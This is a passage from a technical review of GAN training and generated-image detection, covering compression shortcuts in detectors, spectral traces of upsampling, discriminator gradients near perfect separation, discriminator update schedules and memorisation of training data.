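The traces a classifier uses also depend on its design. When generators were trained to fool one ResNet-50, a common image classifier, other ResNet-50s detected only 5% of the generated images. Inception-v3 classifiers still detected 51% of the same images, and the smaller MobileNetV2 classifiers detected 31%. Ten MobileNetV2 classifiers fell into groups despite sharing a design. A generator trained to fool one member of a group usually fooled the rest of it, but often failed completely against another group.

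The result did not carry over to a much smaller GAN trained on handwritten digits. That generator learned to fool the classifier in its loss but not other copies of it. When Pathak and Dufour increased φ, the generated digits became malformed.

### Detectors that learned compression

Detectors of generated images have a harder task because they must work on images from unknown sources. Some do very well on a test set for reasons that have little to do with how the images were made.

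JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A quantisation table in the file's header lists the step sizes used for rounding. Singh and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 real faces and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, all stored as JPEGs. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a random generated image gets a higher score than a random real one, and 0.5 is chance. But when they examined the first 250 files of each kind, all the real images shared one quantisation table and all the generated images shared another, so a program could have separated those files using only their headers.

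The detectors read pixels, not file headers, but compression also leaves traces in the pixels. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the best detector's AUC fell to 0.456, and no detector's performance was distinguishable from chance. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses an image, which may have erased the compression traces. The screenshots also came from different generators and showed different content, so Singh and colleagues could not tell which change caused the failure. With only 80 images, the estimates are imprecise.

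Ricker and colleagues isolated the effect of compression by training three copies of a detector on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. The first copy was trained on both kinds of image with random amounts of JPEG compression. For the second, only the photographs were compressed, and for the third, only the generated images. They then compressed new images at a range of quality settings and recorded how much this changed each detector's estimated probability that an image was generated.

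Compression changed the first detector's average estimate by less than 0.08. It lowered the second detector's estimate by 0.49 on real images and 0.57 on generated ones, so compressing a generated image made it pass as real. It raised the third detector's estimate by 0.62 on real images and 0.25 on generated ones.

Ricker and colleagues found similar problems in all six published detectors they tested. Each was biased by at least one of compression, resizing, rotation or the removal of colour. Enlarging an image made three of them more likely to label it generated. Compression shifted the predictions of one detector, AIDE, towards "real" while its accuracy on one dataset rose, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

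*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) also found a detector that seemed to improve when its test images were heavily compressed. The real images in that test came from JPEG files and the generated ones from PNG files, which store pixels exactly, so further compression at first did less damage to the real ones. But after the study corrected for this difference in format, stronger compression still raised the detector's AUC on BigGAN images from 0.879 to 0.979. The study attributed this to how recompression affects BigGAN's enlarged, low-resolution images.

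Saving real and generated images in the same format removes a detector's simplest shortcut. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image as a JPEG with the same quantisation tables. A stricter method pairs each photograph with a copy that an autoencoder has compressed and decoded, so that the content, layout, size and format match. According to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), this encourages a detector to fit the traces of that one decoder and miss images made in other ways.

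Decoder traces can also appear in real photographs. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) cites evidence that detectors mistake real photographs for generated images when the photographs have been compressed with JPEG AI, a format based on neural networks.

A GAN's discriminator may legitimately use a clue that would be a shortcut for a detector. If the training photographs are JPEGs, their compression traces are part of the data distribution, and a generator that matched the distribution exactly would reproduce them. The GAN objective treats these traces like any other feature of the data, even though someone who only wants convincing faces does not need them.

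### The power spectrum and the traces of upsampling

Many imperceptible differences are easier to describe with a power spectrum. Any greyscale image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. The Fourier transform computes these strengths, and their squares make up the image's power spectrum. The finest stripes possible along a row of pixels alternate between light and dark at every pixel, so their frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Averaging the power over all directions gives a single curve of power P against frequency f.

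For photographs, the curve roughly follows

P(f) ∝ f^(−α), with α close to 2.

Researchers call α the spectral slope because it is the steepness of the line when both axes are logarithmic. At α = 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by four. A larger α means power falls faster and the image contains less fine detail. The spectrum doesn't show where the stripes line up, so a photograph and a meaningless texture can have the same curve.

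Generators distort this curve partly because they build images by upsampling, starting from a very small grid and repeatedly doubling its width and height. One method inserts zeros between existing values, and later filters fill them in. A uniform row c, c, c then becomes c, 0, c, 0, c, 0, which is the sum of a uniform row at c/2 and a pattern alternating between +c/2 and −c/2. The alternating pattern has the highest frequency the grid can represent. In two dimensions, any of it that the later filters fail to remove appears as a faint checkerboard.

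Interpolation, by contrast, tends to produce little power at the new, higher frequencies. Bilinear upsampling, for example, places the average of two neighbouring values between them, which gives a smooth enlargement. The later filters must create the missing detail.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested these tendencies without a discriminator. They trained a generator to reproduce ten images, each from its own latent code, by minimising the squared pixel error. One set of artificial images had half its power concentrated at a low frequency and half at a high one. With bilinear upsampling, the generator learned the low frequency first and reproduced the high one poorly throughout training. With zero insertion, it learned both at about the same speed but left excess power at the highest frequencies.

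Adding a loss that compared the logarithms of the spectra removed that excess. The filters after the upsampling step can therefore correct the checkerboard pattern if the loss penalises it enough. Ordinary squared error barely penalises it because it is so weak.

Schwarz and colleagues also tested whether a good generator's images can be identified from their frequency spectra. They fitted a power law to the highest quarter of each image's frequency range and trained a classifier on the fitted parameters alone. The classifier separated StyleGAN2's faces from real photographs with 99% accuracy, even though the faces had a low FID of 2.8. StyleGAN2's images contain an excess of high frequencies that its bilinear upsampling should not produce by itself, so the discriminator is another possible cause.

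### The dispute over high frequencies

A discriminator might leave these differences in place because it can't detect them. In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argued for this explanation. They changed the strength of different bands of high frequencies in 1,000 real photographs and passed the results to StyleGAN's trained discriminator. Its average output stayed roughly the same unless the altered band was wide.

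Downsampling, the repeated shrinking of an image inside the discriminator, can erase fine detail. If a row of pixels reads 1, 0, 1, 0, averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0.5, 0.5, the same result as for a uniform grey row. Keeping every second pixel gives 1, 1, the same as for a white row. A real discriminator need not lose the stripes, because filters that act before the first downsampling step can respond to them and pass that response on.

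Chen and colleagues added a small classifier that takes only an image's direction-averaged spectrum as input, and averaged its output with the discriminator's. Generated images with unrealistic spectra then count for more in the generator's update, although no gradient flows through the classifier to the generator. The FID improved from 4.40 to 4.06 for StyleGAN on faces, and from 25.87 to 15.17 for SNGAN, a smaller network, on bedrooms.

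Missing high frequencies may not be the whole problem. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the downsampling layers with a wavelet transform, which shrinks the image without discarding anything, and the FID on bedrooms worsened to 148.05. They suggested that the network had trouble learning meaningful content when it received all the fine detail and noise.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They split images into low and high frequencies and recombined the parts. SNGAN's discriminator always scored a real image lower when its high frequencies came from a generated image than when they came from another real image. The second combination was a control, since it also mixed two pictures. The gap persisted even when they exchanged only the very highest frequencies.

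They argued that such a discriminator neglects an image's main content, so the generator learns to adjust fine detail instead of improving shapes. They therefore filtered the high frequencies out of both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator. With this filter, SNGAN's FID improved from 20.05 to 18.54 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 12.46 to 7.17 on celebrity faces. Filtering too much made the results worse, and filtering only the generated images often made training fail.

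In *F-Drop&Match*, Yamaguchi and Kanai (2021) added a faint pattern of a single frequency to an image, measured how much the discriminator's output changed, and repeated this for every frequency. SNGAN's discriminator responded strongly to high-frequency patterns. They also cited earlier findings that image classifiers rely on high frequencies people can hardly see, but lose no accuracy when trained without them.

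F-Drop removes some frequencies from the discriminator's input, so the generator can put anything in them. On celebrity faces, F-Drop improved the FID from 7.98 to 6.86 but slightly widened the average difference between the real and generated spectra. To reduce that difference, the method adds F-Match, a loss that directly compares the average frequency content of a batch of generated images with that of a batch of real ones. With both, the FID was 6.78 and the spectral difference was slightly smaller than with neither.

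Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator without a generator. They used its gradient to change the pixels of ten images directly, with the discriminator comparing each image to a single real target. On the artificial images with two equally strong frequencies, the discriminator corrected both at about the same speed, whichever downsampling method it used, but it failed between the two peaks, where the power was low.

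This suggests that discriminators have trouble with weak patterns, whatever their frequency. High frequencies are weak in photographs, so a discriminator can appear insensitive to the high frequencies themselves. Downsampling still did some harm, since a network without it recovered the target images more accurately than any of the convolutional discriminators, all of which left artefacts.

The strength of the changes may explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues rescaled high frequencies that were already weak, while Yamaguchi and Kanai added a pattern that was equally strong at every frequency. At high frequencies, that pattern could be much stronger than anything a photograph normally contains there. A discriminator that responds mainly to strong patterns would react to the added pattern but not to the rescaling.

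The strength of an artificial pattern doesn't explain the result from Li and colleagues, who exchanged high frequencies between images without adding such a pattern. Their discriminator worked on images of 32 × 32 pixels and did not blur them before shrinking, while StyleGAN's worked on images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and blurred them first. Nobody in these studies ran all three tests on the same discriminator, so the effect of the discriminator's design remains unclear.

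The remedies conflict less than the explanations do. Li and colleagues combined their filter with SSD-GAN's spectral classifier, applying the filter only to the discriminator that works on pixels. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 18.54 with the filter alone, 16.73 with the spectral classifier alone and 15.40 with both. Similarly, F-Drop keeps high frequencies out of the discriminator, while F-Match corrects them separately.

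Correcting the spectrum can also damage the images. When Schwarz and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 further with an extra discriminator that received only the spectrum, their spectral classifier's accuracy on dog images fell from 92% to 66%, but the FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. On faces, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%.

### Restoring fine detail in a trained model

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a case where a discriminator's sensitivity to fine detail was clearly useful. The diffusion models in the study output pixels directly. They arranged scenes well, but their pictures looked too smooth. In pictures from one model, DeCo, power fell by a factor of about 6.0 with each doubling of frequency, compared with about 4.6 in real photographs (spectral slopes of 2.59 and about 2.19).

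The researchers continued training DeCo, an image model, with its original loss plus an adversarial loss. The model receives a noisy image and predicts the clean version. The discriminator evaluated this prediction only when the noise was low enough for the overall layout to be settled. As a control, the researchers trained another copy from the same starting point, on the same data and for the same number of steps, without the adversarial loss. They also tried two other ways of making the images sharper.

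| Version of DeCo | Spectral slope | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control without adversarial loss | 2.59 | 33.27 | 0.361 |
| Control with sharpening filter | 2.23 | 32.3 | – |
| Perceptual loss | – | 34.14 | 0.367 |
| Adversarial loss | 2.24 | 28.59 | 0.406 |

The adversarial loss roughly doubled the power at high frequencies and brought the spectrum's slope close to that of photographs. Recall also rose, so the improvement in FID did not reduce variety. Because the control had the same amount of further training, extra training alone can't explain the gain.

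The sharpening filter produced almost the same slope as the adversarial loss but only about a fifth of the improvement in FID. Such a filter strengthens edges and textures already in the picture. The adversarial loss must have changed something that the slope doesn't measure, probably including which details appear and where.

The perceptual loss compares images using features from trained networks instead of pixel by pixel. It also increased high-frequency content, but it dulled colours and reduced contrast, and the FID got slightly worse.

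The results depended heavily on the choice of discriminator. The best one used DINOv2, a frozen, pretrained image network, with small trainable parts that also took the caption into account. Discriminators trained from scratch left the FID between 32.5 and 33.5, close to the control. The study therefore doesn't show that every discriminator able to detect missing detail can train a model to supply it.

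The evidence from a second pixel model, PixelGen, is weaker. Its recall rose from 0.319 to 0.403, but its FID improved only from 33.94 to 33.20. The comparison also differed, because the adversarial loss replaced a perceptual loss that PixelGen normally uses. Lin and colleagues reported that PixelGen's high-frequency power increased, but gave a spectral slope only for DeCo.

These results are compatible with the benefits of filtering. The GANs that improved when Li and colleagues removed high frequencies were still learning basic shapes, so fine detail could make the discriminator less sensitive to larger faults. DeCo had already learned to arrange a scene, and fine detail was much of what it still lacked. The timing within DeCo's training gives this explanation only modest support. In a separate comparison with a simpler DINOv2 discriminator, FID fell from 31.63 when the adversarial loss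 was applied at every noise level to 31.02 when the noisiest levels were left out.

Lin and colleagues did not find comparable gains in two latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a frozen decoder turns into pixels. For SANA, the best of three adversarial setups lowered the FID only from 36.58 to 36.24, and recall fell. For PixArt-α, both setups made the FID worse. In the versions they measured, the spectral slopes moved away from the value for photographs, from 2.54 to 2.80 for SANA and from 2.72 to 2.86 for PixArt-α.

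The decoder seems to be part of the reason. When Lin and colleagues made equally large changes to PixArt-α's codes and to pixels, the code changes produced 3.5 to 11 times less high-frequency variation in the final picture. Encoding and decoding real photographs steepened their slope to 2.48. The decoder doesn't fully explain the failure, since PixArt-α started at 2.72 and could have moved closer to 2.48 with the same decoder.

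## What a near-perfect discriminator passes back to the generator

A discriminator can detect a difference between real and generated samples without giving the generator an update that helps remove it. The discriminator's accuracy depends on its outputs for both kinds of sample, but the generator's update depends on the discriminator's slope at the generated samples, which is how the output would change if a sample moved slightly. Two discriminators can give the same output for every sample and still have completely different slopes.

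Let s be the discriminator's raw score, so that D = σ(s). For one generated sample, the gradient is the slope of s with respect to the pixels, multiplied by D under the saturating loss and by 1 − D under the non-saturating loss. Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, point out that the two losses therefore move a given sample in the same direction and differ only in the size of the gradient.

*Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes vanishing gradients, which are too small to move the generator, from uninformative gradients, which point in directions unrelated to the real data. Changing the generator's loss can fix a vanishing gradient but not an uninformative one.

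### The saturating loss

Theorem 2.4, from Arjovsky and Bottou, limits the size of the saturating loss's gradient near a perfect discriminator. Suppose that D differs from a perfect discriminator by less than ε everywhere, counting the error in its output and the error in its slope together. Let M be a limit on how strongly the generated samples respond, on average, to changes in the generator's weights. Then the gradient with respect to those weights is shorter than

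Mε / (1 − ε).

The proof uses the chain rule to show that each sample contributes to the gradient at most the slope of D times the sample's response to the weights, divided by 1 − D. At a generated sample, the perfect discriminator's output and slope are both zero, so the slope of D is below ε and 1 − D is above 1 − ε. Averaging over samples gives the bound. With M = 1 and ε = 0.001, the gradient's length is less than about 0.001.

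A discriminator can be very accurate without being flat at the generated samples, and the theorem applies only if its slope there is also close to zero.

Arjovsky and Bottou measured the effect with the frozen DCGANs from their earlier experiment. They trained a fresh discriminator, and after 4,000 updates to it, the generator's gradient under the saturating loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. The fastest discriminators had reached full accuracy long before that point.

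Yi and colleagues showed that rescaling the gradient can be enough to make the saturating loss work. They added a constant C to the raw score inside the generator's loss, which changes the gradient's multiplier from σ(s) to σ(s + C). For a sample with D = 0.01, setting C = 5 raises the multiplier from 0.01 to about 0.60. A DCGAN trained on handwritten digits for 15 epochs began to produce plausible digits at C = 3 and C = 5. The constant doesn't affect the gradient's direction, so the direction must already have been useful in that experiment.

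A generator's gradients can recover after becoming very small. In *Probabilistic Generative Adversarial Networks*, Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2017) replaced the usual classifier with a Gaussian fitted to encoded real images, and froze the generator for ten epochs while the discriminator kept training. The generator's gradients became very small, but returned to their normal size once the generator resumed training.

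### The gradient across a gap of 0.001

The two segments from the earlier example show how the losses differ. The real data lie at height 0, the generated samples lie at height 0.001, and the discriminator is

D = σ(k(0.0005 − y)).

The raw score falls by k for each unit of height, so both losses push a generated sample straight down, towards the real segment. The push has size kD under the saturating loss and k(1 − D) under the non-saturating loss.

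At k = 9,190, the raw score of a generated sample is −4.595 and D is 0.01, so the two gradients are 9,190 × 0.01 ≈ 92 and 9,190 × 0.99 ≈ 9,100. At k = 50,000, the score is −25 and D is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the gradients are about 0.0000007 and 50,000.

| Slope k | D on a generated sample | Gradient, saturating loss | Gradient, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,557 | 0.218 | 557 | 2,000 |
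| 9,190 | 0.01 | 92 | 9,100 |
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000007 | 50,000 |

The gradient points in the correct direction in every row. Under the saturating loss, a steeper discriminator increases the gradient until about k = 2,557. Beyond that, the gradient shrinks because D falls faster than k grows.

At k = 9,190, the discriminator already classifies very well, but the slope of D at a generated sample is still about 91, so Theorem 2.4 gives no useful limit. At k = 50,000, D is almost perfectly flat there, so the gradient has vanished.

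The non-saturating gradient never vanishes, but its size poorly indicates how far the sample should move. The sample is 0.001 from the data, but with the k = 50,000 discriminator, an update of 0.0001 times the gradient would move it 5 units down, 5,000 times too far. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this problem by dividing each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, but they can't correct a wrong direction.

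### What the non-saturating loss minimises

Theorem 2.5 applies when the data and the generator have overlapping densities p and q. If the discriminator is the best possible one, D* = p/(p + q), a generator update with −log D follows the gradient of

KL(q, p) − 2 JSD(p, q).

To derive this, split the loss into two parts:

−log D = log((1 − D)/D) − log(1 − D).

The non-saturating generator loss, −log D, equals log((1 − D)/D) − log(1 − D). For the best discriminator D*, (1 − D*)/D* = q/p, where q is the generator's density and p is the data's, so the first term averages to KL(q, p) over generated samples. The generator's update holds the discriminator fixed and therefore ignores the change in q inside this ratio, but that change adds nothing to the average gradient because probabilities always sum to 1. The second term is the saturating loss with its sign reversed. Since the saturating loss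 has the gradient of 2 JSD, this term contributes the gradient of −2 JSD.

Arjovsky and Bottou thought the minus sign looked like a fault, since it seems to push the distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that it isn't one. With m = (p + q)/2, the whole expression equals

2 KL(m, p),

which is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data.

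This quantity penalises unrealistic samples much more than missing ones. Suppose again that the data consist of cats and dogs in equal shares. A generator that makes only cats scores

2 × (0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

Another generator makes cats and dogs equally often, but half of its images show a malformed animal that appears in only one in a million real images. It scores about 5.8. Fitting a model by making the real examples as probable as possible minimises KL(p, q) instead, which reverses the ranking. The generator with malformed animals then scores only about 0.69, while the one that leaves out dogs scores infinity.

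The non-saturating loss therefore allows mode dropping but doesn't make it inevitable. Shannon and colleagues froze StyleGAN's generator, trained the discriminator a little further, and plotted its scores for real and generated faces. The discriminator could usually tell them apart, but the plot showed no large group of real faces that the generator almost never produced.

The two losses push each sample in the same direction but weight samples differently. The non-saturating loss gives the most weight to samples with low D, while the saturating loss gives the most weight to samples with high D. Because each generator update averages these pushes over all samples, the two losses can lead to different generators.

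Shannon and colleagues tested this with a generator that could only produce a single bell curve and data drawn from two, so it couldn't match the data exactly. Over 4,000 generator updates, it approached the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence under the saturating loss and the minimum of 2 KL(m, p) under the non-saturating one.

Theorem 2.5 says little about thin supports that don't overlap, because KL(q, p) is then infinite and has no gradient to follow.

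### Unstable updates

Theorem 2.6 deals with the non-saturating loss when a perfect discriminator exists. The gradient of −log D is minus the slope of D divided by D. At a generated sample, a perfect discriminator has zero slope and zero value, so any slope or value an imperfect discriminator has there is an error, and the gradient is a ratio of these two errors.

The theorem assumes that the errors in the output and the slope at every point are random noise. They follow bell curves centred on zero, independent of each other and of the errors at every other point. The ratio of two such errors follows a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance. A larger batch doesn't help, because the average of independent Cauchy values is as widely spread as a single one. The distribution is also symmetric around zero, so if we cap the size of the updates, they average to zero and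 give the generator no guidance.

When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with −log D, the gradients grew quickly as the discriminator trained, except when the DCGAN had already converged. The curves also became noisier, a sign of increasing variance. Updates with these gradients clearly lowered sample quality. That could be because the gradients pointed the wrong way or the steps were too large, but we can't tell which from the measured gradient sizes alone.

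Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledged that the independence assumption is too strong. A network gives similar outputs at neighbouring points, and its slope is the derivative of that output. The noise model would also make D negative about half the time at generated samples, leaving its logarithm undefined in those cases.

A sigmoid output D never reaches zero, and dividing its slope by D gives exactly 1 − D times the slope of the raw score. In the two-segment example with k = 50,000, D and its slope are both tiny, but their ratio is a steady 50,000 with no randomness. The infinite variance therefore comes from the theorem's noise model. A steep raw score is enough to produce large gradients without that assumption.

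### Gradients that point to an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that fools a network without altering what the input shows. A generator can receive a gradient towards an adversarial example because the discriminator's loss depends only on its outputs at real and generated samples. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, point out that two functions that agree on those samples have the same loss, whatever their slopes. So if the discriminator could be any function, its loss wouldn't determine the direction of the gradient the generator receives.

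To see how this can go wrong, add a third coordinate, w, to the two-segment example, and let w be 0 for every real and generated sample. Change the raw score to

s = k(0.0005 − y) + 5kw.

The added term is zero on every sample, so it changes neither the accuracy nor the loss. But at a generated sample, the gradient now points mostly along w. With k = 9,190, a step of length 0.001 in that direction raises D from 0.01 to almost 1 but increases the sample's distance from the real segment by about 27%.

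Images have thousands of coordinates in which this can happen. Suppose a raw score rises or falls by 0.4 for each unit of change in any of a picture's 12,288 values. Changing every value by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score increases it by

0.002 × 0.4 × 12,288 ≈ 9.8.

That is enough to take D from 0.01 to above 0.99, though nobody would notice the change in the picture.

Later training can correct a particular mistake of this kind, because once the generator produces samples with w above 0, the discriminator's loss penalises high scores there. *Rob-GAN* (2018) argues that the generator will then easily find other such patterns, and that GANs train faster when the discriminator is robust to small changes in its input.

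In practice, a discriminator's architecture and training constrain the function it learns. Franceschi and colleagues analysed networks with infinitely wide layers, whose training they could describe exactly. In these networks, training adds a combination of smooth functions, one for each training sample, to the initial output. A real sample therefore affects the score at nearby points, including generated samples. The architecture shapes these functions and so helps determine which way the gradient points.

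Franceschi and colleagues tested discriminator architectures on data from eight bell curves arranged in a circle. Instead of training a generator, they moved the generated points directly along the discriminator's gradient. Discriminators without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its result, performed worse than otherwise identical ones with them. The gradients of the discriminators without bias terms formed abrupt streaks towards the origin, which disrupted the points' movement.

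Zhou and colleagues showed that the best unrestricted discriminator sets its output at each point using only the densities of real and generated data at that point. If a generated sample has no real samples immediately around it, the gradient there contains no information about the real data. This argument is limited for neural networks because their outputs at different points are linked, so the gradient can still be useful.

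### Training that succeeds despite a constant divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a generator no guidance in the parallel-lines example. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues trained GANs on this problem in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) to see whether training would fail in practice.

In a space of d dimensions, they generated real data with the formula

x = zW + b,

where z is a single random number from a bell curve, W is a randomly chosen direction and b a randomly chosen position. The generator had the same form, with its own W and b to learn. The discriminator was a network with one hidden layer, which made it more flexible than the generator. Each run used the non-saturating loss and lasted 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates for every generator update.

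Because both distributions were bell curves with known parameters, Fedus and colleagues could calculate the distance between them exactly. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting. They also ran a two-dimensional version in which the two lines started parallel.

In the parallel-line test, the generator converged on the data even though the divergence provided no useful gradient. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions, and the plain non-saturating GAN was more sensitive to its settings than the other methods in the study. The gradient did not vanish with five discriminator updates per step, but 100 updates gave a worse fit than 1, 5 or 10.

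Fedus and colleagues also gave the generator more latent dimensions than the data required. It could still learn the line, but it sometimes produced only a small part of the data when its starting point was poor.

They attributed the success to the −log D loss, which turns tiny differences in the discriminator's output into a strong gradient even where that output is nearly flat, as in the last row of the table above.

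Fedus and colleagues also showed that, for two widely separated bell curves, the non-saturating gradient stays large while the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is very small. Shannon and colleagues replied that the non-saturating gradient is the gradient of 2 KL(m, p), so the example doesn't show that GANs fail to minimise a divergence. Their reply works for bell curves, which overlap everywhere, but it doesn't explain the parallel lines, because 2 KL(m, p) is infinite at every non-zero distance between them.

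Franceschi and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A constant divergence has a zero gradient if we let the best discriminator change along with the generator. But in practice each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, and its score can still increase towards the data.

The parallel-line result is consistent with Theorem 2.4, which concerns the saturating loss and a discriminator that is nearly perfect in both output and slope. It shows that the generator can learn even when a perfect discriminator exists. The poor results with 100 updates suggest that training the discriminator too far can still do harm under the non-saturating loss.

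### When to stop updating the discriminator

Most GANs update the discriminator a fixed number of times for each generator update. Some recent methods instead adjust the balance between the two networks during training. *Fast-Slow Co-advancing Optimizer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to control the discriminator's step size. The controller keeps the steps small while the discriminator is far ahead of the generator. *Two-flow Feedback Multi-scale Progressive Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to balance the two networks.

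Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, use a statistical test instead. The test measures the discriminator's separation, which is its average output on real samples minus its average output on generated ones. For a real sample x and a generated sample y, one version of the test computes

E = 4 D(x)(1 − D(y)) / (1 + a)²,

where a is a chosen level of separation, such as 0.01. If the discriminator outputs ½ on everything, E is about 0.98. For a perfect discriminator it is about 3.92. As long as the separation is no greater than a, E can't average more than 1.

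The method dampens each of these values, so that a single pair can't reduce the result to zero, and multiplies them over successive batches into a running product called an e-process. If the separation stays at or below a, the probability that the product ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often the program checks it. Reaching 10 is therefore evidence that the discriminator has learned to separate the samples, so training then switches to the generator.

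The generator then trains against the fixed discriminator until a similar test gives enough evidence that the separation has fallen below another chosen level, such as 0.05. Training then switches back to the discriminator. Both phases also have a maximum number of updates.

Kim and colleagues first formulated the test using total variation, the largest separation any discriminator could achieve. They noted that, against a finite training set, total variation is always 1 if the generator's outputs vary continuously, because such a generator has zero probability of reproducing a training image exactly. The practical version therefore measures only the separation the current discriminator achieves, not whether the discriminator's slope points towards the data.

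In one experiment, the data formed 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid. The generator failed to learn this structure when training alternated one discriminator update with one generator update, five with one, or one with five. Alternating five updates of each worked, and the adaptive schedule reproduced the clusters most faithfully.

Kim and colleagues then compared schedules on CIFAR-10 under both the non-saturating loss and the hinge loss, another common GAN objective. One alternative, TTUR, updates the networks equally often but with different step sizes. The table gives the best FID from each run, averaged over five runs of 100,000 generator updates.

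| Schedule | FID, non-saturating loss | FID, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator update per generator update | 83.4 | 80.3 |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| TTUR | 35.0 | 31.1 |
| Adaptive | 15.9 | 13.2 |

The adaptive schedule's improvement over five discriminator updates is fairly clear for the non-saturating loss, but smaller than the variation between runs for the hinge loss. With both losses, moving from one update to five helped far more than the adaptive schedule did, so too little discriminator training was the larger problem here. These discriminators also used spectral normalisation, which limits how steep a network can become and may have made the extra updates safer.

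## Memorising the training data as another route to perfect discrimination

Extra discriminator updates also risk memorisation, because the set of real images is finite and training goes through it many times. A discriminator can learn to recognise those particular images rather than how real images differ from generated ones. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, describe both routes to a perfect score. The discriminator can exploit a slight misalignment of the supports, which works even with unlimited data, or it can give high scores to the training points and low scores to everything else.

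A discriminator that memorised the training images could tell them apart from generated samples even if the generator matched the data distribution perfectly, because a generator with continuously varying output almost never reproduces a training image exactly.

### Testing on new photographs

We can tell the two routes apart by testing the discriminator on real photographs that it never trained on. It should accept them as real if it has found a genuine difference, but reject them if it has only memorised its training photographs. Testing it on new generated images wouldn't tell us which route it took, because it would reject them in either case.

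*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* describes an early test for memorisation, in which large critics were trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits and their loss was computed on both those digits and held-out ones. The two losses diverged during training, so the critics no longer gave a reliable estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

The best-known result comes from BigGAN, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) took discriminators from runs that were still producing good images and tested them on ImageNet photographs. The discriminators labelled more than 98% of the training photographs real, but only 50–55% of the held-out ones, regardless of the regularisation method. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set. They considered this consistent with its role, which is to give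 the generator a useful signal rather than to generalise.

The generator didn't seem to be copying the training set. Brock and colleagues searched for the training photographs closest to its images, comparing both pixels and the features of trained classifiers, and the nearest matches looked clearly different.

### Why about half of the new photographs passed

Every photograph in the test was real, so a discriminator that always answered "real" would have scored 100%, and one that had only memorised its training set would have scored close to zero. Brock and colleagues described the actual score of 50–55% as no better than random guessing, but that does not explain why the discriminator, which had memorised its training data, accepted about half of the photographs it had never seen.

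Despite this figure, the discriminator could still have been useful on new photographs, depending on how many generated images it accepted. BigGAN uses the hinge loss, in which every generated image with a score above zero adds more than 1 to the total before averaging. If the average loss on generated images were 0.1, fewer than 10% of them could pass as real. A discriminator that accepts half of all new photographs and 10% of generated images is right 70% of the time on an even mixture. BigGAN's discriminator loss approached zero during training, so its discriminators may have learned general features of photographs as well as memorising particular ones.

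In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's accuracy on training images rose to nearly 100%, while its accuracy on held-out images kept falling, to below 30%. Pure memorisation would bring held-out accuracy to zero, and the steady fall in that direction counts against one informal explanation for the 50%. On that explanation, a network behaves arbitrarily on inputs unlike those it trained on, so about half of the new photographs land on each side of the threshold.

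A discriminator that keeps only a compressed version of its training set might pass new photographs that share the features it kept, but its size doesn't force it to rely on those features. BigGAN's discriminator for 128 × 128 images has 88 million parameters, or about 350 megabytes at four bytes each, while ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images contain about 63 gigabytes of pixel values at that size. Recognising an image, however, takes much less memory than storing it. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking membership in a list, needs about ten bits per item to keep false matches near 1%, or about 1.6 megabytes for ImageNet. Gradient descent may still favour a discriminator that relies on shared features.

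A third proposal tries to explain how a memorising discriminator could train a good generator. It suggests that the discriminator learns to give high scores to a fuzzy region around each training image. The generator's updates move its samples towards these regions, and the discriminator responds by shrinking them, which drives the samples away. The generator therefore keeps moving between the training images instead of settling on exact copies, which no discriminator could tell from the data. Because networks tend to learn simple functions, the samples it produces between the training images end up being plausible too.

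As these regions shrank, they would contain fewer held-out images, which is consistent with the falling accuracy on CIFAR-10. The falling accuracy is also consistent with the compression explanation if a network can store more specific features when it has fewer images to memorise. None of these studies measured how quickly the score drops with distance from a training image at different stages of training, which would be a more direct test.

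Brock and colleagues tested an explanation for the instability of training, but not for the 50% figure. An example contributes almost no gradient when the discriminator classifies it correctly with high confidence. As the discriminator comes close to memorising the training data, the real images therefore stop contributing, and the generated images alone push its outputs down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images at once and receives a sudden large correction.

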